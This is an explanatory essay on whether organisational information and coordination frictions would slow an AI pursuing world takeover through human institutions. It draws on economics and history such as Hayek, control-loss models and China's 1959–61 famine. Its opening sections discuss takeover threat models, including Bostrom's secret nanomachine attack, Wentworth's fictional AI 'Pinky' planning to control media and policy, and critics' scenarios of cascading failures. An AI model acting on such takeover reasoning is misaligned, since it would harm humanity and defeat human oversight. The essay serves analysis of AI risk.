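# Would coordination and information frictions limit an AI that acts through human institutions?

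## What is the argument that institutions would hold an AI back?

Large organisations are bad at pooling what their members know, and groups with nobody in charge are bad at acting together. Economists and political scientists have studied both failures for most of a century, mainly to explain why firms stop growing and why central planning disappoints. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that the same failures would hold back an AI far more capable than any person, because it would still have to get most things done through companies, government agencies, courts and markets. If they are right, an AI with bad aims would gain control of the world more slowly than its intelligence alone suggests, and people would have longer to stop it. People who rely on having that extra time would be in danger if the argument is wrong.

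### Frictions, and two ways to organise

An information friction is anything that keeps a decision-maker from learning what others in the organisation know, or keeps others from understanding the decision-maker's orders as intended. In *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, gives the example of a car dealership whose salespeople don't know which cars the marketing staff are advertising, so a customer who rings about an advertised car meets confusion. This happens because the two groups sit apart and seldom talk, not because anyone is withholding information. Even if marketing passed its list along, someone would have to rework it before the salespeople could use it.

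A coordination friction is anything that keeps several actors from choosing actions that fit together, even when all of them would gain. For example, a city's roads department might resurface a street in May, and the water department might dig it up in June to replace a pipe. A shared timetable would have saved both departments money. Wentworth's essay gives a more serious example from the US invasion of Grenada in the 1980s. The army held one side of the island and the marines the other, but their radios did not work together, so an army officer who needed to reach the marines had to find a pay phone and call through Fort Bragg in the United States. Coordination and information frictions often occur together, as they did here, where the two services' choice of incompatible equipment made it hard for either to learn what the other knew.

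Institutions also face the agency problem, the gap between what someone who delegates a task wants and what the person doing it has reason to do. A homeowner who pays a builder by the hour wants the kitchen finished, but the builder earns more if the work takes longer. The builder also has a reason to be vague about the cause of any delay, so an agency problem tends to produce information frictions too.

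These problems get worse as institutions grow. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) revisit the economist Ronald Coase's question of why one giant firm does not employ everybody, and illustrate the answer with a team building and documenting software. Two people working side by side can keep the whole design in mind and resolve a mismatch immediately. With twenty people in several subteams, meetings take up the day, meaning is lost whenever one person hands work to another, and each subteam drifts towards its own goals. Imas and colleagues attribute these problems to limited human attention and memory, tacit knowledge (which people use but cannot easily put into words or data), and employees' private career interests.

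People can be organised in two basic ways to deal with these difficulties. In a centralised organisation, a single authority takes the main decisions and others carry them out. In a decentralised organisation, many actors decide for themselves and must coordinate their choices. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses the example of a café franchise. If the head office owns the premises and the ovens and takes the decisions, it can coordinate the cafés, but it knows less about their customers. A local manager who owns and runs her own café can act on what she has learnt about the neighbourhood's tastes, but she and the other managers must then agree on anything that affects them all.

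### Acting directly and acting through institutions

The argument from friction concerns an AI that acts through institutions, meaning one that gets results through firms, agencies, courts, markets and their staff. Such an AI might run a company or draft rules that an agency's inspectors then apply. The argument does not cover an AI that acts directly on computers or machines, for example by breaking into a network or steering a robot. A program that shuts down a power station by attacking its controls does not need to persuade any managers.

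People disagree about how much of its plan an AI could carry out directly and how much would have to go through institutions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives an example of direct action, in which an AI works out how to build machines atom by atom, makes them in secret, and at a set time fills the world with nerve gas or mosquito-like robots. The journalist Timothy B. Lee replies in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023) that such an invention would take years of trial and error, machinery as expensive as the equipment that makes advanced computer chips, and a great deal of help from people, who will not help unless they understand what they are doing and why. If Lee is right, even this plan would depend on institutions. Bostrom, whom Lee interviewed, granted the difficulty but thought a cleverer designer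 could choose structures that work without much testing, much as Lego bricks fit together without being measured.

### Wentworth's story

Wentworth's "Potential Bottlenecks to Taking Over the World" (2021) makes the argument through fiction. Brian, who runs an AI program called Pinky, asks it how soon they can take over the world. Pinky answers that it will take at least 15 years.

Brian is appalled, since Pinky's advantages look overwhelming. The program makes thinking a hundred million times cheaper and a thousand times faster, with perfect recall. Within a few years it expects to run the call centres, the advertising business, most of the media and the whole software industry, and to have a few trillion dollars to spend. It should be able to dominate the media within five years and gain effective control over most policy in another five. Even then, Pinky would have little say over which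 symbols and stories the media carry, because those depend on audiences' tastes. It could have more influence over which candidates voters take seriously, and thereby over the details of policy.

Control over policy is worth less than Brian hoped, because layers of human managers stand between Pinky and any actual result. They would game every incentive Pinky could design by satisfying the measure it rewarded and neglecting its purpose. Pinky adds that selection pressure would produce this result even if all the managers meant well, because those whose habits happen to score well rise, whatever they intend. Pinky could become the figurehead of the new order but would have little control over it.

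Brian objects that they need only do better than existing institutions, which are dysfunctional too. Pinky replies that this would just replace dysfunctional institutions with other dysfunctional institutions. Replacing the managers with copies of Pinky wouldn't help either, because in the story copies that learn different things come to use different concepts. The remaining option is to have one central Pinky in charge of everything, but human leaders would start to refuse long before it had captured every organisation.

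Friction among people accounts for only part of the 15 years. Pinky also has to wait for physical experiments, factories, robots and power plants, and it allows at least two years to find a workable design for fusion power before construction starts. Even within the fiction, then, the figure is not an estimate of how much coordination friction would slow an AI down.

Wentworth does not believe the world of his story is realistic. He wrote it for AI Vignettes Day, part of an effort that AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes as writing concrete, plausible histories of the future, partly to check that abstract views about AI have plausible concrete versions. In his preface, he stipulates a world where cheap thinking does not remove the main obstacles, and where coordination is still hard and construction still slow, then adds, "I don't think this is true, but it's useful to think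 about". When a reader asked why a program able to displace the software industry could not simply solve the coordination problem, Wentworth answered that he did not expect the problem to be hard, but that he had seen no compelling evidence that it wasn't and found it at least plausible that no solution exists. The story shows how the mechanism would work, but reasons to think it does work have to come from people who hold the view.

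### The argument in four steps

Put together from the story and from those writers' essays, the argument runs like this:

1. Every large change in the world needs the cooperation of many actors.
2. Central direction of those actors fails for lack of information.
3. Decentralised action by those actors fails for lack of coordination.
4. An AI that works through people inherits both failures.

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama illustrates the claim that large changes need many actors. An engineer at a leading AI firm had suggested that advanced AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama points out that everyone already knows what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents do not want to pay more for water, and unionised waterworks staff do not want automation to take their jobs. Shopkeepers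 object to torn-up streets, the finance minister has other priorities, and in many poor countries armed gangs profit from reselling water and will use violence to continue. An AI might understand all this perfectly and still be unable to overcome it. Several of these people would lose by the change, so their resistance is a conflict of interest, which is harder to resolve than a failure to agree on something that suits everyone.

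The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic reason to doubt that somebody could simply take charge in a 1945 essay, "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Some socialist economists of the time believed that a planning board could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that the knowledge the board would need exists only in scattered pieces, such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty, or where some surplus stock could cover an interruption in supply. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and much of it is out of date before it can reach the centre. Smarter planners would not solve the problem, because they would still lack this information.

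*2023*, an essay by Dean Ball that dates from 2026 despite its title, applies this point to AI. Ball, a former AI adviser at the Trump White House, uses the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as his example. Taiwanese law forbids the firm from publishing some of its knowledge. More important for Ball, some of that knowledge exists only in the way the whole firm works together, so no single employee has it and nobody could write it down. Lee also draws on Hayek, and adds that the armed forces and their contractors, who know the most about making weapons, are unlikely to share that knowledge with a rogue AI that wants a robot army.

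Hayek, however, supports only half of the argument. He thought that decentralised action works, since a market lets the person on the spot use local knowledge. The claim that decentralised action fails needs other support. Part of it is the number of connections required. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig observe that a head office needs one line to each manager, whereas managers who deal with each other directly need far more. With twenty cafés, that means 20 lines to the head office, or 190 pairs of managers who might have to talk. Wentworth's essay offers evidence from pay. Entrepreneurs, senior managers, investment bankers and property developers spend their days getting other people to act together, and they tend to earn a lot, which suggests that the skill is scarce. The inference is loose, because such people also bring credentials, contacts and capital, so at most it shows that coordination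 is expensive.

In the central case too, the frictions probably make large projects harder rather than impossible. Governments and firms do get large things done; the United States built an atomic bomb in a few years. If "fails" meant "always fails", both of the argument's middle steps would be false. A more sensible reading is that each way of organising loses a good part of what its members could achieve. The strength of the whole argument then depends on how large that part is.

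The last step applies the argument to AI, with Pinky's managers as a fictional example. Ball argues that taking over the world involves too many steps that need capital, pass through complex systems that nobody can predict well, depend on knowledge that people deliberately hide, or run into procedures with human oversight built in. He relies on the combination of these obstacles rather than any single one. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee's review in Understanding AI of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that governments and large companies already hold the resources and will not want to give up their power. Lee notes that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but neither gained much political power from it.

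Ball and Lee also rely on the idea that some systems cannot be predicted, however intelligent the predictor. Ball gives the example of a dry planet about to get its first rain. He thinks no intelligence could work out exactly where the rivers will run in 50 years any faster than by waiting to see. This argument is separate from the one about friction, because the limit, if real, would apply even to an AI working without humans. Neither writer concludes that AI is harmless, and Ball expects malicious people to do serious damage with it, some of it possibly catastrophic.

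### What the critics deny

Some critics deny that every large change needs many actors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that large effects often arise through many organisations, but argues that in a sufficiently vulnerable system one consequential action could set off failures that spread without an AI directing them. The paper adds that anyone who claims such a cascade could happen must specify the first action, how the damage would spread and which barriers would have to fail. Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion from biology. In Lee's summary, they guess that a superintelligent AI might need less than a week to learn the language of DNA well enough to design new forms of life, after which it could grow its own factories.

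Brynjolfsson and Hitzig dispute Hayek's point about information. They argue that AI turns local knowledge into data that a head office can store and copy, and lets the office process far more of it than any human staff could. They expect central direction to become more workable as AI improves, and they predict larger firms whose local managers make fewer decisions.

Hayek's admirers, who point to markets, dispute the claim that decentralised groups fail to coordinate, as do people who expect AI to help. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that AI could soon make negotiations among many parties far more manageable, and that a secure AI system could serve as a trusted go-between for information too sensitive to share today.

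Other critics accept that these frictions affect people but deny that an AI would inherit them. Imas and colleagues point out that copies of one model could share their full working state and pursue one objective, so an organisation staffed by copies need not have the same frictions as a human one. *what if superintelligence is just weak* (2026), a reply to Ball, predicts that people will hand their institutions over to AI, which would run the armed forces, the media, biological laboratories and critical infrastructure, perhaps with some human supervision. The reply also rejects Ball's standard, arguing that an AI could defeat humanity without being all-powerful or all-knowing. The AI would only have to be better at things than humans, who also have to work through institutions.

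## Why do leaders of large organisations know and control so little?

The head of a large organisation can demand a report on anything and give an order to anyone, but the reports are often wrong and the orders often change as they pass down the hierarchy. The economist Kenneth Boulding suggested in a 1966 lecture that the heads of large, authoritarian organisations may be working in "purely imaginary worlds" (quoted in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*). Economists and political scientists have traced the problem to knowledge that is hard to pass on, messages that lose information at every layer, subordinates who have a reason to slant their reports, and leaders' limited time.

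### Knowledge that doesn't travel

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) based his case against central planning on a distinction between kinds of knowledge. He granted that a well-chosen committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, since general rules hold everywhere and people can collect them in one place. He was worried about the scattered knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle this week.

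The centre could ask the people on the spot, but it would have to ask for statistics, and statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality. Suppose a ministry learns that a region has 400 working tractors. The total does not show that twelve of them are stuck behind a flooded river, and that one village cannot plough this week without them. By the time an official has asked about rivers, the water may have gone down. Hayek thought that planners underrate this difficulty because national totals look steady. The totals are steady because people make small adjustments every day, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver.

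People could put much of this knowledge into words, given time, but tacit knowledge is harder to pass on. A machine operator who can hear that a bearing is about to fail may be unable to describe the sound to a colleague, let alone to a ministry.

Markets avoid part of the problem by using prices. In Hayek's example, a source of tin dries up, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and tens of thousands of users economise without knowing which happened. The Polish economist Oskar Lange, whose work Hayek was answering, believed that a planning board could imitate this by raising the prices of goods that ran short and cutting the prices of goods that piled up. Lange's scheme reduces what the board has to know, but the board would still have to sort goods into categories broad enough to manage, and it would probably react more slowly than traders do.

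Hayek was writing about whole economies, and there is less to know about a single firm or ministry. But departments inside a firm seldom trade with each other at market prices, so the head office often lacks even the price signal that the tin users had.

### What each layer loses

Even knowledge that can be passed on can be distorted along the way. In the 1960s Gordon Tullock and Anthony Downs, who applied economic reasoning to government bureaus, argued that orders become distorted as each official passes on a slightly altered version. Downs concluded that leaders' control weakens as organisations grow. The economist Oliver Williamson modelled this idea in 1967. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out, and called the shortfall that builds up over successive layers "control loss".

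Williamson took his evidence from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions sometimes turned into their opposites. In one chain of eighteen people, each copying the previous person's sketch, an owl became a recognisable cat. The participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Officials have an easier task than Bartlett's participants, because they can reread a memo or ring the person who wrote it, but they can still misread written orders.

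Suppose each hand-off keeps 90 per cent of a message. An organisation with seven levels has six hand-offs between top and bottom, so an order from the top reaches the shop floor with 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, of its content. If the leader first needs a report from the shop floor, the information goes through six hand-offs on the way up and the order goes through six more on the way down, which leaves 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent.

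The number of levels depends on how many people each manager supervises. If each manager has ten subordinates, an order can reach a million workers in six hand-offs. With five subordinates each, it needs nine, and if each hand-off preserves 90 per cent of the order, only 39 per cent survives. Managers with five subordinates have more time for each of them, so each hand-off should be more accurate, but accuracy would have to rise to about 93 per cent to match the flatter organisation. Anything that let managers supervise more people would reduce the number of levels. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) derives conditions under which AI would make such flatter hierarchies cheaper.

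As an organisation grows, control loss reduces the share of its work that serves the leader's aims, but the total amount of such work still rises. In Williamson's model, if each manager has ten subordinates, adding a layer multiplies the workforce by ten and the work that serves the leader's aims by nine. The head of 100,000 workers gets the equivalent of 59,000 perfectly obedient ones, and the head of a million gets the equivalent of 531,000. The cost of managers eventually outweighs the gain from adding layers, and for Williamson this limits the size of firms.

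Nobody has measured the 90 per cent figure, and the multiplication assumes that no one who passes on a garbled message corrects it. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller built a rival model in which monitoring stops errors from accumulating, so organisations can grow without limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this model, arguing that a copy cannot be more faithful than the original. Their argument seems hasty, since a manager who knows what an order is for can often tell that part of it is wrong and correct it.

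Their own simulation adds a feedback loop. A boss decides what to ask based on what she already knows, so a slightly false picture leads to slightly wrong questions, which bring less useful answers. In eight of ten simulated organisations, control collapsed suddenly within 100 rounds of decisions, at unpredictable times, even though every subordinate was honest. The other two collapsed in longer runs. The result depends heavily on how fast answers are assumed to worsen as questions do. When van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn let the quality of answers fall in proportion to the quality of questions, control did not collapse. It collapsed only after they made answers deteriorate faster than that. They justify the change with experiments in which people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them, but the experiments do not establish how much faster answers should deteriorate.

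### Reports from people with something to gain

A leader can correct honest errors fairly easily by repeating the order or asking two people the same question. Repetition helps much less when the people relaying the message gain by changing it.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an informed person will reveal to a decision-maker whose interests differ somewhat from their own. In their model, the informed person can say anything without penalty and the decision-maker can't check it, which economists call cheap talk. They found that the informed person reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

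Suppose a regional manager knows how much stock her region needs, while head office knows only that the amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. Head office wants to send exactly what the region needs, but she wants ten units more because running out would embarrass her. If head office believed exact figures, she would add ten to every request. Head office would learn to subtract ten, she would start adding twenty, and soon the figures would be useless. She can still be believed if she reports only "low" for needs below 30 or "high" for needs above it. Head office then sends 15 or 65 units, the middle of each range. If she needed exactly 30 units, she would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so she has no reason to use the wrong word when she needs more or less than 30.

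Head office is right on average but has lost the detail. The manager is worse off too, because her region now gets badly mistaken deliveries. If she wanted only one extra unit, she could credibly use seven grades instead of two. If she wanted 25 or more, head office could learn nothing from what she said. The model probably understates how much people would reveal if they dislike lying or will have to work with the same boss next year.

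A subordinate may also shade a report to agree with the boss. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this can happen even when the boss wants the truth. *Why Yes Men*, a post on Overcoming Bias, explains how. A boss asks an employee to research and estimate some quantity. She has a rough guess of her own and wants to reward careful work, but she may never learn the true figure, so she can only check whether the employee's answer is close to her guess. An employee who finds that a product will sell 60,000 units, but suspects that the boss expects 100,000, therefore has a reason to report a number in between. The boss can allow for flattery in general, but she can't tell how much of this particular answer is based on research. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to weaken the link between pay and performance, accepting less effort in return for more honesty.

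Fear makes both problems worse. If a leader punishes people for bringing bad news, the gap widens between what subordinates know and what they want the leader to believe. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a wider gap means fewer credible grades. At the extreme, every province reports a record harvest whatever the harvest was like, and the leader learns nothing from the reports. Stalin's government executed the officials in charge of the Soviet census of 1937 because it disliked their results, which gave their successors a strong reason to report a larger population.

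### Too much for one person to read

Even complete and honest reports would overwhelm the person at the top. Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, pointed out that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. A leader of a million people who spends 30 hours a week listening has about a tenth of a second for each person each week. In Williamson's account of growth, an executive who was already fully occupied before an expansion can learn about the new divisions only by giving up some detail about the old ones.

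Hierarchies are partly a way of saving attention. In a model the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000, workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to a manager, who solves what she can and passes the others up. If each of three layers solves 80 per cent of the problems it receives, only 80 of 10,000 reach the leader above them. The leader can spend time on the hardest problems, and the organisation doesn't have to train every worker to solve rare ones.

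The saving also limits what leaders know, because they see an unrepresentative sample of the organisation's work, chosen by other people. A problem reaches them only if someone lower down recognises it and admits to being unable to solve it. A supervisor will not report a fault if she wrongly believes she has fixed it, or if she doesn't want her manager to hear about it.

### Grain quotas and the Chinese famine

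China's famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, and economists have used it to test what happens when a central government acts on bad information. The state had closed the private grain markets. Every autumn it took a quota of grain from each area for the cities, for export and for storage, and people in the countryside lived on what was left.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that the countryside still held about 2,329 calories per person per day after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest. By their cautious estimate, people needed 804 to stay alive and 1,871 to do heavy work. The average was enough, so the deaths must have come from how the food was distributed. Meng, Qian and Yared also found that death rates were higher in provinces that grew more food per head, a pattern that appeared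 only in the famine years.

They argue that this happened because the quotas could not respond to the harvest. The government set them early in the year from verified figures, which were usually at least two years old because verification often took more than twelve months. Meng and colleagues show the effect with two imaginary farming regions that each need 100 tons. The government sets each region's quota from its expected harvest, and then the harvest falls by a fifth.

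| Tons of grain | Region A (better land) | Region B (poorer land) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 |
| Fixed quota | 106 | 29 |
| Left in a normal year | 144 | 141 |
| Harvest after a fall of a fifth | 200 | 136 |
| Left after the same quota | 94 | 107 |

The two regions together still have 201 tons, just above the 200 they need, but people on the better land go hungry.

To measure how much this mattered, Meng and colleagues estimated what the government would have expected each province to grow and compared it with the province's probable output. They reconstructed that output from weather, land and population because officials had falsified the harvest figures at the time. Deaths rose with the gap between expected and actual output, and Meng and colleagues calculate that the inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths. The range depends on a statistical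 model of what would have happened under flexible quotas, ignores differences within provinces, and is not evidence of what anyone in Beijing knew. It is still good evidence that stale information can do enormous harm in a system that acts on it.

In a preliminary draft, *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) put more of the blame on false reports. Mao Zedong had promoted officials who supported the Great Leap Forward, his campaign for very rapid growth, and purged cautious ones. Local officials competed to announce miraculous harvests. Between July and September 1958, the record claim for rice rose from about 24 tonnes a hectare to about 450. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures exaggerated their grain output that year, by between 13 per cent (Jilin) and 308 per cent (Shandong).

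The leaders knew that officials were exaggerating, but greatly underestimated by how much. In November 1958 the vice-premier in charge of agriculture told Mao that the harvest, corrected for inflated claims, would be 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. A later recalculation put it at 200 million. In 1959, as output fell by 15 per cent, the state cut the area sown with grain, collected more of the harvest, and exported more grain than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s.

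Fan and colleagues used the actions of each level of government as evidence of what it knew. Beijing decided how much grain to move out of a province, while provincial officials decided how much of the collected grain to sell back to hungry villages. Provincial officials were already selling more back to the worst-hit areas in 1959, but Beijing's transfers did not favour those areas until 1961. Fan and colleagues also dispute that the quota system was inherently rigid. After floods in 1954, for example, the state cut collections in Hubei province from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons. They conclude that Beijing did not adjust the quotas in 1959 and 1960 because it did not know that it needed to.

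Historians who have worked in the party archives disagree. Frank Dikötter's *Key Arguments*, a summary of a book on the famine, calls the idea that the state took too much grain by mistake "largely a myth", at most partly true of autumn 1958. *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (Dikötter, 2010) adds that Mao received many reports of the suffering and pushed for still larger collections. *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Zhou, 2016) finds that the failure was soon evident and that officials deliberately ignored it. *Tombstone*, a review in the London Review of Books, is more cautious. It praises Dikötter's history but notes that the available archives leave many questions about Mao's part at each stage unanswered.

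The pattern in the grain transfers cannot settle this dispute, because it would look the same whether Mao did not know or knew and did not care. Fan and colleagues reply that peasants were Mao's base of support and that he eventually reversed course. There is strong evidence that officials lied to their superiors on a huge scale, but it remains unclear whether the lies deceived Mao or merely suited him.

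### Growth figures and night-time lights

False reporting is hard to study because the true figures are usually unknown. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported growth in national income with satellite measurements of light at night, which rises with economic activity and which governments can't easily fake. In data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did for the same increase in light. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so that a true rate of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7.

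The comparison assumes that, without manipulation, the link between light and income would not depend on how democratic a country is. But autocracies might grow in ways that produce less light, for example by building more factories and fewer lit streets. Several findings in an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), count against this explanation. The gap is wider in years of slow growth and in the year before an election, when a government has more to gain from good figures. It also appears in investment and government spending, which outsiders can hardly check, but not in exports and imports, which trading partners also record.

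Martinez therefore makes a good case that governments free from scrutiny publish inflated figures. This doesn't show that their leaders believe the figures, since a ruler may well have ordered the exaggeration. In China, at least some of the exaggeration seems to come from provinces overstating their growth to the national government. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, then a provincial party secretary and later prime minister, said in 2007 that such figures were "for reference only". He preferred measures such as electricity use.

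### How leaders fight back

As Li's habit suggests, leaders know that people mislead them and take steps against it. One of the oldest is to go and look. Late in 1960 Mao asked his security guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Early the next year Liu Shaoqi, the second most senior leader, spent two months in his home province, and Fan and colleagues credit that visit with making the leadership understand the scale of the famine. But learning about one province took two months of a senior leader's time, and most of the deaths had occurred by then. Local officials had also staged what leaders saw on earlier tours of the countryside.

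A leader can also set up rival channels, so that no single chain of subordinates controls what the leader hears. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* (1984) used simulations of organisations with 3 to 11 levels to compare several such remedies, including dual hierarchies and mentoring. A second chain can help a lot. If a fact has a 53 per cent chance of surviving one chain of six hand-offs, it has a 78 per cent chance of surviving at least one of two independent chains. But the organisation has to pay for both, and when they disagree the leader must work out which to believe. The chains may also not be independent. China's local statistics bureaus could in principle have checked the officials' harvest claims, but they answered to those same officials. The former head of the national bureau advised provincial directors to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the real figures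 in case Beijing asked for them.

Outside checks avoid that weakness, because a foreign customs office or a free newspaper doesn't depend on the official whose figures it contradicts. In the draft by Martinez, the signs of exaggeration disappear among countries that have signed up to the International Monetary Fund's stricter standard for publishing statistics, although honest governments may be the ones most willing to sign. Grain prices would have been such a check in China, since they would have shot up wherever food ran out. The state lost that warning when it closed the markets, and it lost another by controlling the press. A leader who allows such checks also lets rivals and the public see the bad news, which many autocrats refuse to do.

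Inside an organisation, the usual equivalent is an audit. The economists Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that if workers can't tell when a supervisor is watching, extra layers of supervision need not limit a firm's growth. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn consider that later work refuted this result. Surprise inspections also deal with shirking better than with honest misunderstanding, and somebody has to supervise the inspectors. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, found that closely monitoring supervisors' judgements can itself create yes men. Firms therefore tend to use fixed bureaucratic procedures for pay and promotion, even though everyone can see that these sometimes reward the wrong person.

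Fixed rules also contributed to the trouble in China. Meng and colleagues suggest that the quotas were inflexible not only to save effort but also to discourage false reports. Local officials had long under-reported harvests to keep grain back, and at other times over-reported them to win promotion. A quota that doesn't depend on this year's report gives officials less reason to lie, but it also stays the same when they truthfully report that the crop has failed.

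Leaders can also give up on knowing everything and leave decisions to the people on the spot, as Hayek recommended. They must then trust subordinates to share the leader's goals and to coordinate their decisions without orders from above.

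## Why do groups without a central authority fail to act together?

Groups whose members decide for themselves can fail to coordinate for several reasons. Members may gain by leaving the work to others. Members who all want the same result may hold back because each doubts that the rest will act. A plan that everybody likes may need so many separate agreements that one of them falls through. These failures need different remedies. For example, a bonus may persuade a reluctant worker to do her share, but it won't help if another department has lost a form she needs.

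### When it pays to leave the work to others

Suppose two crews fish the same lake. If both limit their catch, the stock stays healthy and each crew earns £30,000 a season. If one fishes hard and the other limits its catch, the first earns £40,000 and the second earns £10,000. If both fish hard, each earns £20,000.

| | Second crew holds back | Second crew fishes hard |
|---|---|---|
| **First crew holds back** | £30,000 each | First £10,000, second £40,000 |
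| **First crew fishes hard** | First £40,000, second £10,000 | £20,000 each |

Each crew earns £10,000 more by fishing hard, whatever the other does. So both fish hard, and each ends up £10,000 worse off than if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Better information wouldn't help, because the crews face the same problem even if they understand the table perfectly. Promises wouldn't help much either, because a crew that believes the other's promise still earns more by breaking its own.

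The two crews can avoid overfishing if they expect to share the lake for years. Each can hold back until the other cheats, then fish hard every season after that. A crew that cheats gains £10,000 once and loses £10,000 in every later season, so cheating doesn't pay as long as the chance of another season is always above 50%. This works less well with two hundred crews, because one crew's extra catch is hard to notice and the others can punish it only by overfishing the lake, which hurts everyone.

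The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that size alone can stop a group from pursuing its interests, because each member bears the full burden of contributing but gets only a share of the benefit. He was disputing a view widely held by social scientists of the time, that people with a common interest would act on it much as a single person acts on a private one.

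Suppose every £100 spent on lobbying brings a county's farmers £300 in higher prices, shared equally among them. If there are two farmers, one who spends £100 gets £150 back and has good reason to pay. If there are a thousand, one who spends £100 gets back 30 pence. The thousand farmers would still gain as a group, and they may all agree on the goal and how to reach it, but none of them has a selfish reason to pay.

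Olson concluded that a large group of self-interested people will act together only if somebody compels them or offers a separate reward to those who contribute. In his account, labour unions usually need some form of compulsory membership to survive. A large farm lobby might attract members by selling them cheap insurance, and its political influence would be a by-product of that business. Small groups do better, although they usually contribute less than would be best for the group as a whole, and the largest member tends to bear a disproportionate share of the cost. If a landowner with half the county's land gets back £150 from each £100 she spends on lobbying, she may pay for all of it while her neighbours pay nothing.

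The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts that the argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". It is wrong as a literal prediction, since people vote, give blood and join protests. In laboratory games where players can put money into a common pot, they typically put in around half of what they have at first and less in later rounds. The thesis holds up better as a claim about a tendency to hold back, which grows stronger as groups get larger and individual contributions get harder to see.

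Greater intelligence alone does little to remove a conflict of interest. Someone who wanted the waterworks staff in Fukuyama's example to cooperate would have to compensate them, force them or find a way to do without them.

### When everyone wants the same thing

Groups can also fail when nobody would gain by cheating. Suppose some hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave and catch a hare alone, which is a poorer meal. A hunter does best by staying if he is sure the others will stay, but he should go after a hare if he suspects that one of them will leave. Each may also suspect that the others have the same doubts. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau.

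Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested a version of the problem with seven levels of effort. Each player secretly picks a level from 1 to 7, and the payoff depends on the player's own choice and the lowest choice in the group. In a later version with slightly lower payoffs, each extra level of effort costs the player 10 cents, and each extra level in the group's lowest choice pays every player 20 cents. Everyone earns 90 cents if all pick 7, and 30 cents if all pick 1. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 loses 30 cents.

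The players cannot talk, but they play repeatedly and learn the lowest choice after each round. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) compiles several such experiments, including those by van Huyck and colleagues. The table shows their results in the fifth round.

| People in the group | Number of groups | Groups where everyone picked 7 | Groups where someone picked 1 |
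|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Adding a third person to a pair caused most of the loss of coordination. Once a large group had fallen to the lowest level, it did not recover in further rounds.

In *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) traced the pattern to uncertainty about what other players would do. A simplified choice between 7 and 1 shows why group size matters. Picking 1 earns 30 cents for certain. Picking 7 earns 90 cents if everyone else does the same and loses 30 cents if anybody picks 1, so it is the better bet only if the chance that everyone else picks 7 is above one half. In a pair, each player needs to be just over 50 per cent confident that the other will pick 7. In a group of 15, each player depends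 on 14 others. If their choices are independent, she needs to be about 95 per cent confident in each of them, because 0.95¹⁴ is roughly one half.

These results are puzzling, since firms and towns far larger than 15 people manage to coordinate. Weber suspected that the way groups grow might explain this, because few large organisations start out large. In five groups, all 12 people played from the start, and the lowest choice fell to 1 in every group. In nine other sessions, two people started and the experimenter added the rest slowly, almost always one at a time. The newcomers could see the results of every earlier round, and everybody knew that they could.

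Three of these nine groups reached 12 members with everyone still picking 7, which no group of that size had ever done in such an experiment. In two others, the lowest choice stayed at 5 and 3 respectively for most of their time at full size. Another group reached 12 members with a lowest choice of 4, which then fell, and in the remaining three the lowest choice had already fallen to 1. In three further sessions, the newcomers waited in another room and did not learn how the group had played. The lowest choice in all three of those groups had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members.

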